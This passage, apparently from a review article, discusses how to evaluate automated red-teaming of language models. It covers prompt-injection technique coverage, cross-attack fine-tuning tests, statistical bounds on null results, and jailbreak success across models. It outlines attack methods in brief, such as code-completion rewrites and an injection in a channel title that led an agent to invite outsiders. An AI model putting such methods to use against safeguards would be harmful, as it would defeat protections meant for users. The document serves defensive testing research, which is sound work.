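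Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each attack three times and normally kept a label only if it appeared at least twice. On a calibration sample, about 11% of the sub-technique labels from a single call were wrong, and a single call missed about 13% of the correct ones. Voting should reduce these errors. The model's safety filter also blocked some calls, which removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios from the count and 5% of those from *Climbing the Hill*. If the filter blocked unusual attacks more often than common ones, it lowered those attackers' measured coverage.

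An attacker that stops at its first success misses other techniques that would have worked. Suppose each of 100 scenarios is vulnerable to the same ten techniques. An attacker that always tries them in the same order and stops after succeeding will record only the first. If it shuffled the order for each scenario, it would almost certainly record all ten. AUTOPI tries obfuscation near the end of its list, so its results probably understate how often obfuscation works. A developer who wants to know which techniques work in a scenario can let the search continue until the budget runs out.

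Technique counts also depend on how many techniques each attack combines. The fixed seed, a single template, counts towards five. On IPI Arena, a benchmark of 41 scenarios from the public injection competition, PIMiner's injections combined 5.2 techniques on average and AUTOPI's 1.6. In samples of eight successes, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AUTOPI 8.8. On AgentDojo, AUTOPI covers more than PIMiner, but only once the samples reach about 60 successes.

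A label shows that a technique is present in a successful attack, but not that the attack needed it. A developer could check by removing one technique at a time and rerunning the attack. Some techniques may work only in combination. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs. AUTOPI has tested only single sub-techniques, although its attacker model sometimes adds others without being asked to.

Finally, a coverage score doesn't account for anything the list leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis treat the completeness of PIATLAS as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove. If researchers added six techniques and AUTOPI succeeded with none of them, its coverage would fall from 31 of 34 (91%) to 31 of 40 (78%), even though neither the attacker nor the defender had changed. PIATLAS also excludes images altered without readable text and most of the choices that define a training environment, such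 as where the injection is placed. ASPIRE found an injection in a Slack channel's title that made an agent invite outsiders to the workspace. An attacker restricted to message text would miss that weakness even if it covered every technique on the list.

### Training on one attacker's finds and testing with another's

Kwon and colleagues' cross-attack test compares attackers without a list of techniques or an embedding model. For each attacker, they fine-tune a separate copy of the defender to refuse the attacks that attacker found. They then test every copy against every attacker. If attacker A still breaks the copy trained on B's attacks, but B can't break the copy trained on A's, A has probably found weaknesses that B missed. The table gives the success rates for four attackers against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each row is an attacker, and each column after the first two is a copy trained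 on one attacker's attacks.

| Attacker | Original defender | Trained on ordinary GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

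Training on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks stopped nearly everything, while Stable-GFlowNet still broke every copy trained on another attacker's finds.

The test and a count of groups can rank two methods differently. Rainbow Teaming's successful attacks formed 33 groups and the ordinary GFlowNet's only 18. But a copy trained on the GFlowNet's attacks blocked almost all of Rainbow Teaming's, while the GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded 64.1% of the time against the copy trained on Rainbow Teaming's. That figure varied widely over three trials (standard deviation 29 percentage points), but the gap between the two results is large, so Rainbow Teaming's extra groups evidently added little protection.

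The raw success rates depend on both the variety and the strength of the attacks. Against the copy trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded only 3.0% of the time, but that was 40% of its original success rate, while Stable-GFlowNet kept 24% of its own. Jailbreak-R1's attacks may therefore have had less in common with the ordinary GFlowNet's than Stable-GFlowNet's did. Against the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, however, Jailbreak-R1 kept about 7% of its original success rate.

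A copy can also do well by refusing too many requests, so developers who use the test need to check how each copy responds to harmless ones. They should also train every copy on the same number of attacks, so that a larger collection doesn't have an advantage.

Developers want to know how much protection a collection of attacks provides, and with these controls the cross-attack test measures this more closely than technique coverage does. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AUTOPI's attacks, so it is unclear whether training on attacks that cover 31 techniques instead of 21 makes a model more robust. To help settle this, they propose training defenders on the attacks each attacker finds, with equal budgets, and then testing them against adaptive attacks kept out of training.

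## What a test that finds nothing can show

Researchers calculate technique coverage from successful attacks, so they have nothing to count when every attack fails. The developer still has to decide whether the model is robust or the attacker was too weak, too repetitive or made too few attempts to break it.

### From zero successes to a bound

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

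p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

After 300 failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on the attacker's success rate is about 1% per attempt. If the true rate were higher, a test of 300 attempts would have more than a 95% chance of at least one success. A lower rate can still be dangerous. At 0.2% per attempt, all 300 attempts would fail about 55% of the time, but an adversary who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time.

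The bound applies only to attacks sampled the way the tester's attacker samples them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested Qwen2.5-7B behind SAGE, a defence that makes the model assess each request before answering. One attack randomly scrambled words and changed capital letters in 100 harmful requests, with 100 tries per request, and never succeeded. After rewriting the requests as code-completion tasks, they succeeded on 22 of the 100 with the same number of tries.

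The sample size for estimating how many requests the failed attack can break is 100, the number of requests tested, because repeated tries on one request reveal little about the others. Zhang and colleagues put the upper bound at 3.6%, slightly above the 3% given by 3/n because they used a two-sided interval. Treating the attack's 10,000 failures as independent attempts would give a bound of 0.03%.

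### Why a trained attacker strains the assumptions

Attempts can be copies of one another. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that the code-completion attack sent identical text every time to a model set to give its most likely answer, so the 100 attempts were one attempt repeated. They recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, which gave 0.97 to 1.00 after they fixed the problem. The ratio can also be low without this fault, for example when a filter returns the same refusal whenever it blocks something.

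Mode collapse causes a milder form of the same problem. An attacker that writes 82 fictional requests for every translation would include only about 12 translations in 1,000 attacks. If all 1,000 failed, the bound would be 0.3% for fiction but 22% for translation. Reporting only the 0.3% bound would hide how little the test revealed about translation.

An attacker that learns during the test has no fixed success rate. Its early failures come from a weaker policy than the one it ends with, so pooling them with later failures makes the defender look safer. A developer can avoid this by freezing the attacker's weights and then running it on new scenarios. However, the resulting upper bound on the success rate applies only to the frozen attacker, and a real adversary can keep learning.

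### Estimating the kinds not yet found

When some attacks do succeed, the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next success will be of a new kind. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the Enigma cipher. The formula is

chance of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / total finds

If 30 of 50 successful attacks use fiction, 16 use translation, 2 use role play, 1 uses encoding and 1 claims authority, then two kinds appear only once and the estimate is 2/50, or 4%.

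Small samples make the estimate unstable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers one question 15 times and produces six different answers, three of them only once. The estimate is 3/15, or 0.20, close to the assumed true value of 0.21. If one of those three had repeated the most common answer, the estimate would have been 2/15, or 0.13.

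With no successes, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. A fuzzer that has found no bugs can still count the paths its inputs took through the program, and the chance of reaching a new path serves as an upper bound on the chance of finding a bug. Red-teamers could similarly count the kinds of attack that failed, but the bound would not hold, because a language model samples its replies and a kind of attack already counted can work for the first time on its thousandth try.

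A collapsed attacker causes a different failure. If all 100 of its successes use fiction, no kind appeared exactly once and the estimate is zero. This means the attacker is unlikely to produce anything new, but the defender may still have other weaknesses. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives a parallel from phone apps, where a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find a bug that only a low battery triggers, so its statistical guarantees don't cover that bug.

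The estimate of remaining risk is too low when the testing tool learns from its earlier tests. In his first experiments, Böhme found the estimate reasonably accurate even for a fuzzer that adapts. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later showed that standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for such tools. A tester who relied on these estimators might stop orders of magnitude too early.

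Counting several kinds per attack can make the estimate too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program in which the hundredth input enters a new region and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. An attack that combines five rare techniques would inflate the estimate in a similar way. The paper instead counts the inputs that contain at least one item seen only once, which gives 3/100 in the same example.

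### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test reveals more if it records how close each attack came to working. Two prompts may both fail, although one would succeed once in 10,000 tries and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives far more prompts than its developer can test:

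1. Estimate the probability p that each test prompt draws the harmful output.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that matters in deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000.

Suppose the best prompt in 100 works 0.001% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 0.01% of the time. Then −ln p falls from 11.5 to 9.2, a factor of 0.8. A straight line implies the same factor for each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is about 0.06% for the best prompt in 10,000 and 0.28% for the best in 100,000.

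Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. A smaller test counted any reply containing a key term, and its forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would produce such a reply more than half the time.

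The method assumes that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that adversaries don't adapt to the model. It can therefore forecast what more prompts from a frozen attacker would achieve, but not what a newly trained attacker would find.

### More attempts and stronger attackers

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the effect of more tries on the same requests. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of being broken per try, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If n tries per request have been made, the predicted success rate for N tries is

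ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from fitting the curve to the test results. If attacks broke 60% of requests within 100 tries and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 tries is about 80%.

Their forecasts for 1,000 tries per request, based on results from 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which projects each request's observed success rate forward, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. A developer who takes a null result as proof of safety makes the same mistake.

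This method doesn't help when no request breaks, though, because the best-fitting curve then predicts zero success for any number of tries. Feng and colleagues also tested only models that attacks broke on at least 72% of requests within 1,000 tries, so the method may be less accurate on hardened models. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that, in experiments on mid-sized open models, success did not follow a fixed power law as attempts increased, which is another reason to be cautious about long extrapolations.

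The attacker's ability matters as well as its persistence. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran jailbreak attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and defender. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Their median curve is

ln[S / (1 − S)] = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

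S is the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds within 25 tries. δ is the attacker's value of ln[q / (1 − q)] minus the defender's, where q is a model's MMLU-Pro score. An attacker that scores 60% would succeed on about 31% of requests against a defender with the same score, 8% against one that scores 80%, and 2% against one that scores 90%.

At a 2% success rate, a test of 50 independent requests would find nothing about 36% of the time. An attacker that also scored 90% would break about 31% of the same requests. A null result from a weak attacker may therefore hold only until a stronger attacker becomes available.

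The curve is inaccurate for some models. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that training could make an attacker much stronger than its general ability suggests. Staged training had this effect on the attacker in *Climbing the Hill*.

### Proof that the attacker can find a weakness

Laboratories often include a sample that should test positive, to check that the test works. Red-teamers can do the same with a defender they know is weak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did something close to this when they ran the same jailbreaks on four models for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. They call a jailbreak universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

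| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 guided by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The results for Grok and Gemini show that the jailbreaks were not simply useless. Zero successes in 1,000 random combinations is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the random combinations were a uniform sample, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain for Claude Fable 5.

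Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows how much this omission can matter for the same model. Fixed templates, such as encodings and role play, produced 17 confirmed successes in 46,956 attempts on Claude Fable 5. They therefore broke at most 0.2% of the 7,826 requests, while an adaptive search broke 5%.

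A more demanding control is to plant weaknesses of varying difficulty in copies of the defender and measure how many the attacker finds. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness. If the attacker finds 90% of comparable planted weaknesses, a test that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If it finds only 30%, the chance is still about 41%. These figures hold only if the planted weaknesses resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure.

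An unprotected copy of the model is another useful control. If that copy can't answer the harmful requests either, the attacks may have failed because the model lacks the knowledge, rather than because its safeguards worked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses this comparison in its scoring, counting a reply as a success if it earns at least half the score of a reply from a model without safeguards.

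### What testers should report

The most basic information about a test that finds nothing is its budget, including any compute used to train the attacker. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the number of attempts before the test, reporting both per-attempt and cumulative results, and explaining what happens after an early success. If the number of attempts isn't fixed in advance, a tester could stop just before the first success and report that the test found nothing.

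Testers should also describe the attacker's access to the defender. Damianakis and Psounis told AUTOPI both the user's task and the attack goal, which a real adversary would rarely know. They note that their results don't estimate real-world risk or set an upper limit on what other attackers could achieve. Finding nothing is stronger evidence when the attacker had generous access, such as being able to see the defender's reasoning and try out draft attacks.

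Only genuine attacks should count as attempts. *ADVERSA* (2026) found that its trained attacker sometimes refused to attack or drifted from its goal, and that the refusals made the defender look more resistant than it was.

When a test finds nothing, the judge's most important error is missing real successes. If it recognises a share T of them, the tester should divide the bound by T. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the HarmBench classifier recognised 27 of 48 successes, which would raise a 1% bound to about 1.8%. This correction assumes the judge misses all kinds of success equally often. To guard against false alarms, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

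Finally, testers should list the environments and techniques tried, with the number of attempts for each. Without those counts, a reader can't tell whether the attacker tried translation 500 times or 12.

### Using null results in release decisions

A developer has incomplete evidence when deciding whether to release a model, and a failed attack by a capable, well-funded attacker is better evidence than no test. Running the same attacker on successive models can also show whether a new version is more vulnerable. A limited test can still set a minimum standard. Timm and colleagues take failing their test to mean that a model lacks protections other developers already use, but they don't take passing as a guarantee that it is secure.

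The number of attempts adversaries can make is a strong reason not to rely on a pass. Ruling out a success rate of 0.001% takes about 300,000 independent failed attempts, and an adversary who made a million attempts at that rate would expect ten successes. Testers also don't represent every adversary. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges this about its own large human red-teaming programme. The programme paid participants once they had extracted half the detail an unprotected model would give, so they had little reason to look for anything worse.

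A null result also doesn't show how much harm an undiscovered jailbreak would cause. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks is based on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack and how easy it is to discover. A failed search is mainly evidence about the last of these. A jailbreak that takes months to find could still be very damaging once someone publishes it.

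Developers have an incentive to accept weak tests, because a small budget or a poorly trained attacker makes a null result more likely. Relying on null results is therefore much easier to justify when the developer fixes the budget in advance and shows that the attacker can find known weaknesses. Even then, it makes more sense to block a release because of a failed test than to approve one solely because of a passed test. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combines safety training with classifiers, access controls and monitoring, which can limit the damage from a jailbreak that testing missed. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears, since adversaries can use it as their attacker model.
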